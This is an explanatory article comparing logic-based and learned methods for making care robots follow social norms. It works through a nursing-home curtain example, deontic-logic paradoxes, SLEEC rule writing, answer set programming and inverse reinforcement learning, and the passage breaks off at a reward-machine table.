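# Logic-based and learned approaches to robot reasoning about norms: predictability, explanation and failure

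## Two ways to make a robot follow norms

A norm is a shared or imposed standard, such as a traffic law or a table manner, that makes an action required, allowed or forbidden in some context. Robots that work in homes, hospitals and streets are subject to many of the same norms as the people around them, and engineers have tried two main ways of getting robots to comply. A logic-based, or symbolic, system stores norms as explicit formulas and derives conclusions from them by fixed rules of inference. A learned, or connectionist, model is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. Today it is usually a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more trust, partly because they mean different things by "predictable" and "explanation".

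### A request to open the curtains

One morning in a nursing home, a resident sitting undressed on the bed asks a care robot to open the curtains on a window that faces the street.

The robot has an obligation, which is a norm that requires an action, to do what residents ask. On most mornings it also has permission to open the curtains, since the norms of the home allow it. But it is prohibited from exposing an undressed person to the view of strangers. The obligation and the prohibition conflict only until the resident is dressed.

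The duty to carry out residents' requests may well be an explicit norm, written in the home's instructions. The norm about curtains and nakedness is probably not written down anywhere, but human carers follow it, and expect it of each other, without ever stating it. Such unspoken norms are common. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) observe in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that communities display few of their laws on signs, and that people may state norms in speech even less often.

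Some norms, called contrary-to-duty obligations, take effect only when someone has violated another obligation. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) discusses an example popular with logicians, in which the regulations of a holiday cottage say that there should be no dog, but if there is a dog, there should be a fence. Similarly, if the robot has already opened the curtains while the resident is undressed, it ought to close them again at once, a duty that the bare prohibition on opening them does not include.

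Before the robot can apply any norm, it has to work out what the resident wants. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners use the literal words and the situation to infer what a speaker means. The resident might have said "Can you open the curtains?", which is literally a question about the robot's abilities. Linguists call this an indirect speech act, an utterance whose intended act differs from its literal form. Even the plain command doesn't fully show what the resident wants. The resident may mean "when I'm dressed", may have forgotten about the window, or may know exactly who can see in and not care. In that last case the request could itself count as consent, and the prohibition might no longer apply.

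### How each system reaches a decision

A logic-based robot divides the problem among several components. One turns the request into a formal goal. Others supply the facts that the person is a resident, that they are undressed, and that people in the street can see through the window. An inference engine combines these facts with the stored norms, including some rule that ranks privacy above prompt service, and derives that opening the curtains is forbidden for now. The planner, which chooses a sequence of actions, then searches for another way to achieve the goal, such as fetching a dressing gown first.

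All of this depends on grounding, the linking of symbols to what is actually in the room. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) deliberately write norms about abstract roles, actions and objects, with qualifiers such as "must" and "must-not", and connect each abstract term to something concrete in a separate step. In their example, children playing football in a meadow use two trees as goalposts and make a boy named Tom the goalkeeper. The same norms can regulate a match between robots if someone redoes the connections. Likewise, one privacy norm could serve every bedroom in the nursing home. But while the children can make a tree a goalpost by agreeing on it, whether a resident is undressed is a fact that the sensors have to detect correctly. If they report "dressed" when the resident is wearing nothing, the robot will reason correctly and still open the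 curtains. It will also open them if nobody thought to write the privacy norm.

A learned model takes in the camera image, the request and any standing instructions as numbers, passes them through layers of weighted connections, and produces a proposed action, perhaps "offer the resident a dressing gown". At no step must it look up a norm and apply it. Anything the model learned in training about nakedness, windows and nursing homes can affect the result. Programmers don't have to foresee the particular situation, but they also can't open a file to check that the privacy norm is there, or that it will still have its effect when the resident is half-dressed and the request comes from a visitor.

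### What "predictable" and "explain" can mean

Norms matter partly because they let people predict what others will do, and a robot whose behavior nobody can predict is hard to live with. But writers on robot norms use "predictable" for at least three different properties.

One is repeatability: the same input gives the same output. A language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same request differently on two mornings. Engineers can largely remove the randomness, but this helps less than it seems to, because a camera almost never delivers exactly the same image twice. What a nursing home needs is for irrelevant differences not to matter, and there learned models still slip. Capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can be enough to make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, according to the research that Griffiths, Lake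 and colleagues (2025) review in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*

Predictability, in the strict sense, is how well someone who knows the system and the situation can tell in advance what the system will do. If a robot follows ten rules, a nurse could work out its verdict on paper. With ten thousand rules, the nurse would need a theorem prover, a program that searches for derivations, but would still have an answer before the robot moved. There is no comparable shortcut for a large learned model, so people usually find out what it will do by running it on the situation or on one that looks similar.

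A guarantee is a proof that violations cannot happen, or that they happen no more often than a stated rate. It doesn't require knowing what the robot will do. Suppose a learned planner proposes actions and a separate module, an action filter, blocks any opening of the curtains while the sensors report "undressed". No one could say whether the robot will fetch a gown, call a nurse or start a conversation, but it will not open the curtains while the resident is undressed, as long as the sensors are right. By contrast, a robot that opens the curtains whenever anyone asks is perfectly repeatable and easy to predict, but it will expose an undressed resident every time someone asks.

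The word "explanation" also means different things for the two approaches. Suppose the resident's daughter asks why the curtains stayed shut until ten. A logic-based robot can produce the record of its derivation: the request, the fact that the resident was undressed, the privacy norm, and the ranking that put privacy first. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the behaviour. A language model answers by generating new text. That text may mention privacy, and privacy may have tipped the decision, but a plausible account given afterwards can be wrong about what caused the decision, and the daughter cannot tell from the wording. The derivation record is also limited, because it begins with the facts as the robot received them. If the vision component mistook a towel for a dress, the record will show valid reasoning from the false premise that the resident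 was dressed.

### Where the dispute came from

The argument between logic-based and learned approaches began over human minds. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compared two accounts of how thinking works. In the classical account, thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a conventional computer does. In the connectionist account, it happens in a network of simple units that add up the activity they receive, and the weights on the connections are the network's only memory. The paper's best-known objection to networks is about what it called systematicity. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This is expected if the mind builds sentences out of parts, whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book could know one sentence but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the connectionist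 account does not explain why minds never have such gaps.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, answered that networks can have structured representations too. He proposed combining a vector for each role, such as the one who loves, with a vector for whoever fills it. But he agreed, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) recount in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, that systematicity comes almost automatically with symbols and takes considerable ingenuity to get out of a network. For a robot, this affects whether a norm carries over to new cases. A formula that protects undressed residents has a variable for the resident, so it covers a man who moved in yesterday. A trained network may cover him too, but its architecture does not ensure it.

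The dispute reached machine ethics in 2006, when one issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* carried an article from each side. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) argued for logic in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They proposed that robots perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic, a logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. People choose the ethical code and specialists formalise it. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and consults its human overseers. They pointed out that ethicists already work by stating principles and reasoning from them, and that logic had served computer science well. They also argued that a proof that software will behave as expected is a better basis for trust than a record of passed tests, because software can pass many tests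 and still fail the next one.

Bringsjord and colleagues imagined two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The other could delay another patient's costly painkiller to save the hospital money. The researchers set out four candidate ethical codes and proved that only one of them ensures that both patients receive proper care. The proof assumes that the robots always meet their most stringent obligations, and it does not address whether a robot can recognise a patient in pain. It is useful for establishing what follows from a code, but it does not guarantee that a robot will be safe.

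They raised three worries about their method. People will break norms, and the method did not yet specify what a robot should do then. Proofs can be slow, although they expected no more than about four million formulas and thought provers could handle them. Finally, they called the approach "impotent" if people cannot formulate a code for the robot. Unspoken norms make such a code harder to formulate. Anyone can state the norm about curtains once the problem has come up, but someone has to think of it beforehand to include it in the code.

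Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, explored whether a machine could make moral judgments without principles. The idea came from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who had suggested neural networks as a possible model of how people learn right from wrong. Dancy is a particularist, which means he holds that moral judgment does not rest on general rules. Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases such as "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved", each marked permissible or impermissible, and then tested it on 38 more. Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that it sorted the new cases fairly well. But the network could pick up a bias about men or women unless the training set matched every case about Jack with the same case about Jill. As with John and the girl, a verdict on "Jack kills Jill" does not automatically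 carry over to "Jill kills Jack".

The network had more trouble reclassifying cases than classifying them, and it gave no rationale for its verdicts. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) later examined a version with 24 hidden units, the units between input and output, and plotted how it represented 326 cases. One killing that the network labelled impermissible was closer, by a statistical measure of distance, to the permissible cases, evidently because of its other features, such as escape from an imposed burden. An outsider could therefore recover something like reasons from the network's internals, though Guarini wrote that the network itself could not represent or offer reasons to anyone.

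### What language models have changed

Some premises of the 2006 debate no longer hold. Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that machines could not work directly with natural language, so nobody could just give a robot Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in English and tell it to comply. Engineers can now do almost that. They write the house rules into a model's instructions as ordinary text and add the camera image and the request, and the model writes a plan for the robot's motor skills to carry out. Guarini's first network learned from 22 invented cases, whereas large language models train on trillions of words and word fragments. Much of that text describes how people behave around each other, so the model may well have absorbed norms that no programmer would have listed. The model will also give reasons for its choices when asked, but it is hard to know whether to believe them.

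Researchers still disagree about whether the old objection about systematicity has also lost its force. Griffiths and colleagues think that modern networks match people at combining familiar ideas in new ways on the same tests, and they point out that people are not perfectly systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake (one of Griffiths's co-authors) and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network learns miniature languages whose words stand for coloured discs or for ways of repeating and rearranging them. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it did poorly with rules even slightly different from those in its training, and that it often behaved unsystematically on the kind of problem it was trained on.

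That network is a specialised one trained on an artificial task, so its failures are little direct evidence about the much larger models that now plan for robots. The weaknesses that Griffiths and colleagues themselves report in vision-language models are more relevant to the nursing home. These models can fail to attach the right property to the right object and can make mistakes with statistically rare combinations. A robot that sees a dressed visitor beside an undressed resident has to attach "undressed" to the correct person. Goodale and Mascarenhas also distinguish between a network that behaves systematically and one whose design explains why it must. An operator who knows only that a robot has behaved well is relying on the kind of evidence that Bringsjord and colleagues distrusted.

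### What human norms demand of a robot

Both approaches need some definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues define it as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they do insist that others queue at the counter. A robot that only counts how often people do something will confuse habits with norms.

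They derive a list of requirements from this definition and some early survey work. A robot must keep track of whether a norm prescribes, prohibits or permits an action. It must also recognise context, because norms vary from scene to scene. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to one scene. Context includes the place, the time of day, who is present and in what role. For example, opening the curtains is acceptable in the lounge at noon but violates a norm in a bedroom while someone is dressing. In 2019 Malle and colleagues judged that machines could not recognise such relations. Vision-language models now can, though unevenly.

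Norms also vary in strength. English speakers largely agree on how to rank phrases from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and from "suggested" to "required". A robot needs a scale like this to choose the least serious violation when every available action breaks a norm. The strength of a norm is separate from how widely people share it. The eight leading norms for the scenes in the survey ranged in prevalence from 94% to 21%, so a robot that treated them all as universal would often be wrong.

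Finally, people learn norms from explicit instruction, from other people's behaviour, from the good or bad consequences of that behaviour, and from expressions of approval or disapproval. Prohibitions are hard to learn just by watching what people do, because someone who complies with one usually does nothing visible. A robot could watch carers close the curtains every morning for a year while residents dressed, and still not be able to tell whether the carers were respecting privacy or keeping out the draught. It would learn more from hearing a trainee reprimanded for leaving the curtains open.

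Malle and colleagues add that systems which learn only to match behaviour or earn rewards cannot express what they have learned or detect conflicts between norms. This criticism does not strictly apply to a language model, which can state norms fluently, but the norm it states may not be the one that shaped its action. Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid in which designers supply a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, and the robot revises and extends it by learning from the people around it, asking for advice when necessary. Paul Bello co-wrote both this 2019 paper and the 2006 paper that argued for proof.

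## Writing norms as logical rules

Malle and colleagues wanted designers to give a robot its first norms and let it learn the rest. Writing down even one norm takes several people and many decisions. One procedure for doing so produces SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Its standard example is a robot told to open the curtains.

### From a principle to a rule

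Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, worked out the procedure for a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a speaker and a touch screen. It can call a support team and control the lights and curtains, and its user wears a smart watch that detects falls. The people who write its rules include carers, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and future users. They begin with principles that are too general to program, such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. For each principle, they look for a concrete proxy that the robot can act on. Following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy, and keeping an undressed user out of sight is a proxy for respecting privacy.

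The group then compares the proxies with what the robot can do. A robot that cannot detect distress cannot apply a rule about it, so the group has to drop the rule or ask the engineers for another capability. New capabilities can also bring new norms. For example, software that recognises emotions may create a legal duty to disclose its use, so one of the paper's finished rules requires the robot to inform the user.

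The curtain rule initially requires the robot to open the curtains when the user tells it to. The group asks what harm this could do, notices the threat to privacy, and adds a defeater, a condition under which the rule does not apply. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal may upset the user, so the group reviews the amended rule and adds another defeater. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

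Each addition to the rule involves a trade-off that someone has to defend. Townsend and colleagues record that refusing protects privacy but compromises autonomy and psychological health, and that giving way to distress does the reverse. They leave the group to judge which matters more in the situation and accept that some disagreements will remain. The group stops refining the rule when further changes no longer increase its confidence in it.

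Later work keeps this cycle. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rule writers add exceptions until no two rules require conflicting operations at the same time. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues use a small formal language in which each rule has a trigger and a response and may have a condition, a time limit and a list of exceptions. They also count cancelling the robot as a good outcome if nobody can find rules and capabilities that fit together.

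### What "unless" means

Once the group is satisfied, an engineer has to translate its English into logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) did this for the curtain rule in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. The original wording uses "tells" for both the user's requests and the robot's statements, which need different symbols in a formula. Separating these two meanings is easier than translating the word "unless".

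Suppose someone says that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome. It follows that if Ana is not in Rome, she attends. Most listeners will also infer that if she is in Rome, she stays away, but the speaker could add without contradiction that she might join remotely from Rome. The philosopher Paul Grice called the second kind of inference a conversational implicature. Listeners draw it from the speaker's choice of words, but it is not part of what the words mean, and the speaker can cancel it. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine and translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A".

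Under the stronger reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" would mean that the robot has a duty to open them if, and only if, the user is dressed. This conflicts with the exception for distress, because when the user is undressed and distressed, the robot both has and does not have a duty to open the curtains. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the robot would then have every duty its vocabulary can express.

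The weaker reading also has a drawback, because it can leave out a prohibition that the rule implies. A carer who writes "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" surely means that the robot should keep them shut when the user is undressed. Under the weaker reading, a planner could open the curtains in front of an undressed user for another purpose, such as better light for the cameras, without breaking any rule. SLEEC rules deal with this by adding "in which case" and stating what the robot should do when the exception applies. Pragmatics therefore matters well before the robot has to understand a resident, because the engineer has to notice what the rule's writer implied and decide whether it belongs in the formula.

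English also leaves open how several exceptions fit together. In the translation that Troquard and colleagues chose, distress matters only if the user is undressed. They mention another grouping, in which the last exception overrides everything before it, and the language of Calinescu and colleagues works that way. Both groupings give the same result for the curtain rule, but they would differ if the rule ended "unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot calls a nurse". If the user were dressed and highly distressed, the robot would open the curtains under the translation by Troquard and colleagues, but call a nurse under the language of Calinescu and colleagues.

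### The curtain rule as a formula

The formula has three variables for what the robot senses: *a* (the user asks it to open the curtains), *d* (the user is dressed) and *h* (the user is highly distressed). Three more stand for duties: *o* (to open the curtains), *n* (not to open them) and *s* (to say why not). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

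When the user has asked, the formula gives these verdicts:

| User | Calm | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Open the curtains | Open the curtains |
| Undressed | Keep them closed and explain | Open the curtains |

To get the verdict for a calm, undressed user, the robot adds the facts *a*, ¬*d* and ¬*h* to the formula. These satisfy the condition of the middle part, so *n* and *s* follow. The conditions of the other two parts are false, so nothing follows from them. Troquard and colleagues also checked that the formula produces no spurious duties, such as a duty to explain a refusal when the robot is not refusing.

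### When a reading is missing

The table assumes that the robot knows whether the user is distressed. Suppose the user is undressed and facing the wall, and the emotion software returns nothing. The only premises are then *a* and ¬*d*. In classical logic, it follows that the robot ought either to open the curtains or to keep them closed and explain, but neither duty follows by itself. A robot that acts only on duties it can prove could not choose between them unless someone had given it a fallback.

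The same rule in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, does produce an answer. With the variables spelled out and the syntax simplified, the program amounts to this:

```
open   :- asks, dressed.
open   :- asks, not dressed, distressed.
refuse :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
```

In each line, the robot has the duty on the left if everything on the right holds. But "not" here means negation as failure, so "not distressed" counts as true whenever the program fails to prove "distressed". If there is no reading of the user's distress, the program treats the user as calm and the robot refuses.

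The program treats users as undressed until something shows that they are dressed, so the curtains stay closed if the camera fails. That may be the right default, but nobody in the elicitation group chose it. It comes from the engineer's choice of language, and even the name of a variable can affect it. If the engineer had called the fact "undressed" and written the first line as "open if asked and not undressed", the curtains would open on request when the camera failed. Both programs match the English rule when all the readings arrive, so a lawyer who approved that rule would have no reason to suspect a difference.

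Answer set programming (ASP), a relative of Prolog, lets the engineer distinguish unknown facts from false ones. An ASP program can have several solutions, called answer sets, each a set of conclusions that fits all the rules. ASP has two kinds of negation. Default negation, "not p", holds when there is no proof of p. Strong negation, "-p", holds only when there is a proof that p is false. If neither p nor -p has a proof, p is unknown. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) apply both kinds of negation to norms in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. An engineer could use them to add a rule for when distress is unknown, perhaps having the robot ask how the user feels, but the group would have to decide what it wants in that case.

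An example from Calinescu and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. Their care robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must not call. The exception is meant to respect the user's autonomy. But "does not assent" covers silence as well as refusal, so the rule also forbids the call when the user is unconscious and help is most urgent. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. To apply it, the robot needs a new way to detect whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

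An operator could skip translating the rule into logic and paste the English version into a language model's instructions. The robot would still have to act in some way when the user is facing the wall, but no one would have decided how it should act.

### Obligation as an operator

In the curtain formula, *o* and *n* are ordinary variables. Unlike deontic logic, the logic used here does not connect them as duties to do and not to do the same thing. If another rule produced *o* while this one produced *n*, a consistency check would find no conflict unless the engineer had added that the two cannot both hold.

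The best-known version is standard deontic logic, which Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) set out in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. Its formulas start from simple statements such as *p*. One can join formulas with ¬, ∧, ∨ ("or") and →, and put O ("it is obligatory that"), P ("it is permissible that") or F ("it is forbidden that") in front of any of them. O is enough to define the others. Pφ means ¬O¬φ, so something is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory, and Fφ means O¬φ. Informally, Oφ is true when φ holds in every acceptable world, and there is always at least one such world. Three principles govern O:

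- If φ is a theorem, so is Oφ.
- O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If an obligatory state of affairs brings another with it as a matter of obligation, the other is obligatory too.
- Oφ → ¬O¬φ. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The first two imply that whenever φ → ψ is a theorem, so is Oφ → Oψ. This means that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty, which leads to a puzzle named after the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Let *m* be "you mail the letter" and *b* be "you burn the letter".

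1. You ought to mail the letter: O(m).
2. If you mail it, then you mail it or burn it: m → (m ∨ b). This is a theorem.
3. Hence O(m) → O(m ∨ b).
4. Hence you ought to mail the letter or burn it: O(m ∨ b).

Burning the letter satisfies the new obligation but still violates the old one, so a robot that checks every duty will detect the violation. It is dangerous, however, for a planner to treat each derived duty as a separate goal. If a robot ought to fetch a dressing gown, it follows that it ought to fetch a dressing gown or open the curtains. The planner could then choose to open the curtains because that is quicker.

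Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle is more serious because it affects every contrary-to-duty obligation. In it, the neighbours of a man named Jones need help. Let *g* be "Jones goes to help" and *t* be "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Jones ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be the case that he tells them if he goes: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t).
4. He does not go: ¬g.

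All four statements can plainly be true together. But lines 1 and 2 give O(t) by the second principle, and lines 3 and 4 give O(¬t). The third principle rules out having both, so the logic turns a description of an ordinary lapse into a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* finds that none of the quick repairs works. Giving up the third principle removes the formal contradiction, but in logics of this family a single clash of duties still makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as g → O(t) makes it redundant, because it then follows from line 4 alone, since a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) also makes it redundant, because it then follows from line 1.

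Some repairs that avoid the contradiction still have an odd result. If you ought to keep a promise and, having broken it, ought to apologise, the logic combines the two into a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones avoid this by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. In their system, the ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, and the actual obligation is to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which kind should guide action. A planner would need to know which to follow.

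### Rules that give way

A different response is to let norms have exceptions. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) extends defeasible deontic logic, in which a norm is a defeasible rule. Its conclusion normally holds, but an applicable rule for the opposite conclusion can defeat it. If one of the two rules is known to be stronger, its conclusion holds; otherwise the logic draws neither conclusion. Other rules only block a conclusion and never support one, which is close to what a bare "unless" expresses. For example, a norm may forbid driving on weekends when the air is polluted, and a blocking rule may lift the ban in an emergency without creating a duty to drive.

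The logic expresses contrary-to-duty obligations with a connective, ⊗, that puts duties in order. "Undressed ⇒ keep closed ⊗ close again" means that if the user is undressed, the curtains must stay closed, and if they do not, the robot must close them again. Jones's case becomes two rules. Under the first, he ought to go, and if he does not, he ought not to tell the neighbours. Under the second, if he goes, he ought to tell them. When he stays at home, the second rule's condition is false, so it creates no duty to tell them that would conflict with the duty not to.

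Using the connective involves an assumption about what counts as compliance. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract under which a customer must pay within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays the 10% complies if the contract is written as one chain, but breaks two rules if it is written as three separate ones. The chain suits the contract, where money makes up for delay, but it suits the curtains less well, because closing them again does not undo what people in the street have seen.

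Gupta and colleagues treat an obligation in answer set programming as a constraint, which can rule out possible worlds but never adds a conclusion. The constraint that Jones must go lapses once the program can establish that he is not going. Only two worlds satisfy the remaining norms, one in which he goes and tells his neighbours and one in which he does neither. Since he stays at home, only the second remains, and there is no contradiction. If it is not yet settled whether he goes, however, the program accepts both worlds equally, although he neglects his neighbours in one of them. A planner free to choose between them would need another reason to prefer the world in which he helps.

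Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. The solver looks for the solutions with the lowest penalty, so these break a duty only when that is unavoidable. In Ross's case, their program derives a duty to mail the letter and no duty to burn it, though it still allows the agent to do both until someone adds that this is impossible. They also warn against treating a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception. In one version of the holiday cottage example, there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. Encoding this as permission for white fences would be wrong, because a white fence still breaks the rule, though less badly than any other fence.

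These methods determine what the robot ought to do, but they don't ensure that the robot does it. Schmitt (2025), in *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions*, tested norms written in answer set programming on simulated agents that learn to cross a slippery grid. In one example, an agent must not share a square with another moving figure, and if it does, it must go straight ahead. The agents learned static norms but had serious difficulty with changing norms and contrary-to-duty obligations. Their planner had no information about how the other figure would move, and the agents could slip into violations that the plan did not account for.

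### How hard the reasoning is

Troquard and colleagues think that rules from the SLEEC procedure do not need deontic logic, because the group writing them has already worked the exceptions into a regular pattern. They found that translating a rule into a formula without deontic logic increases its length at most quadratically, so a rule twice as long may need a formula four times as long. They also found that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

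The proof rewrites each logical clause of the form "x or y or z" as the SLEEC rule "if not x, then z, unless y". A set of SLEEC rules can therefore encode any problem made up of such clauses, a type known to be hard. The difficulty disappears if every condition is a negated variable and every duty an unnegated one, but even the curtain rule breaks that restriction.

In practice, this matters less for the robot than for the people who check it. When the robot has all its readings and each duty is simple, it only has to determine which exceptions apply. The hard questions are about situations with unknown facts, or about all possible situations at once. Twenty-five yes-or-no readings have more than 33 million combinations. Modern solvers often handle problems of this size well, and computation time in the defeasible logic of Governatori and colleagues grows only in proportion to the size of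 the rule set.

### Where written rules work and where they fail

Written rules work best when the tasks are few, the sensors are known and someone is answerable for each decision. A nurse can read the curtain table before the robot arrives. A daughter who thinks that distress should never override privacy can point to the cell she objects to, and an engineer can change it without retraining anything. The procedure also exposes disagreements early, which is useful even if the group ends up cancelling the robot.

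The rule offers little help in situations the group didn't imagine. Townsend and colleagues concede this, and cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules could cover every conceivable circumstance. They point out that the robot could safely open the curtains at night with the lights off, but their final rule leaves out this exception. The rule also doesn't allow for a user who knows who can see in and doesn't mind. It makes the robot either open the curtains or refuse, whereas a human carer would probably fetch a dressing gown.

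The rule's terms are also vague. A person in a hospital gown is neither clearly dressed nor clearly undressed, and someone has to decide how much agitation counts as "highly distressed". The formula does not include the cause of the distress either. If a resident who is crying over a phone call asks for some daylight, the robot will open the curtains and expose her to the street, even though she was not upset about the curtains being closed.

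Writing rules by hand is also laborious. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, most of them from outside engineering, to write rules from descriptions of what a system can do. They wrote 233 rules, and the researchers' software found 40 problems in them, about one for every six rules. The software looks for conflicting rules, redundant rules, and sets of rules that forbid something desirable or fail to prevent something harmful. The participants found writing in the formal language slow and frustrating, partly because the early version of the tool did not point out typing errors or undefined terms. In a later test, four people all understood and fixed problems faster with an improved version.

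Some bad combinations of rules are easy to miss because each rule looks sensible alone. Townsend and colleagues list a rule that the robot must close the curtains before dressing the user, except on the third floor or above, where presumably nobody can see in. Their rule about opening the curtains has no such exception. On the fifth floor, the robot may therefore dress a resident in front of an open window, but if the curtains are closed, it must refuse to open them for a calm, undressed resident who wants them open.

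In the example from Calinescu and colleagues, a smoke alarm obliges the robot to call for help within two minutes. If the alarm goes off just after a user has fallen and declined assistance, one rule requires the robot to call and another forbids it. One solution they suggest is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute. That removes the conflict, but the robot is then bound by a fallen user's refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire.

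## Learning norms from behaviour and instruction

Writing rules by hand is slow, and people leave out norms that they follow without thinking. A robot could instead learn norms by watching people or taking their corrections. It can store what it learns as a reward function, which scores each possible action so that good behaviour earns the highest total. It can also store what it learns as explicit norms, which are statements that people can read, dispute and change.

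### Rewards and stated norms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step an agent observes a state, such as its position in a shop, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's policy, its way of choosing an action in each state, to increase its total reward. A designer who wants the agent to respect norms can reduce the reward for every violation, but the agent then has to commit violations before it can learn to avoid them.

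In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches a demonstrator, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's choices are close to optimal, and then trains on that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so demonstrations alone cannot settle which is right. Suppose shoppers always keep to the left of an aisle. A reward for keeping left explains this, and so does a reward for staying close to the milk, which is on the left. Robots trained on the two rewards will behave alike while the milk is there, but differently if the shop moves it to the right.

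Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, compare this with what they call norm inference, in which the robot looks for a logical formula that explains what it saw. Their formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A search program varies and recombines candidate formulas. It prefers short ones that make this difference as negative as possible:

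Viol(observed behaviour) − Viol(random behaviour)

Viol is roughly the number of time steps one would have to delete from a record for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. Subtracting the score for random behaviour filters out norms that anyone would satisfy by accident, such as "stay inside the building" when the doors are locked.

### Paying before leaving the shop

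The two approaches differ most over norms that depend on history. For example, the norm that a shopper must pay before leaving can be written in temporal logic as (¬left) U paid, where U means "until". If a robot's state contains only its position, its state on the square in front of the exit is the same whether or not it has paid.

1. If it has paid, it should go out.
2. If it has not paid, it should turn back to the till.
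3. Its state is the same in both cases, so any reward that depends only on the state and the action is the same too.
4. The same action is therefore best in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong.

No choice of numbers solves this problem, because it comes from the Markov assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next and to its value.

Kasenberg and colleagues tested a norm of this type in a simulation of care. A patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent, and the robot must act on the most recent signal. The robot's state records whether it has just given care and whether a signal has just arrived, but not what the patient last said. In each of 500 trials, an inverse reinforcement learner learned from 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each and then acted on the reward it had inferred. In every trial it acted wrongly on between 30% and 70% of the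 steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the patient wanted, which is about as good as choosing at random.

They did not run norm inference on the same task. Temporal logic can express the consent norm, so their method could find it in principle, but they expected the search to take a long time because the formula is complex. The experiment therefore shows a limit of rewards that depend only on the present, but it does not show whether norm inference would have done better in practice.

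Giving the robot a memory, such as a "paid" flag in its state, would let an ordinary reward differ between the two situations at the exit. Kasenberg and colleagues argue that neither the robot nor its designers know in advance which part of the past will matter to a norm the robot has yet to learn. Storing the whole past doesn't help, because the robot never encounters the same history twice. They accept that a system could learn what to remember along with the reward.

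A reward machine is one way to do that. It consists of a few nodes, which serve as the memory, and a table that gives the next node and the reward for each event. For the shop, it might look like this:

| Current node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Pays at the till | Paid | 0 |
| Unpaid | Leaves | Unpaid | −100 |
| Paid | Takes another item | Unpaid | 0 |
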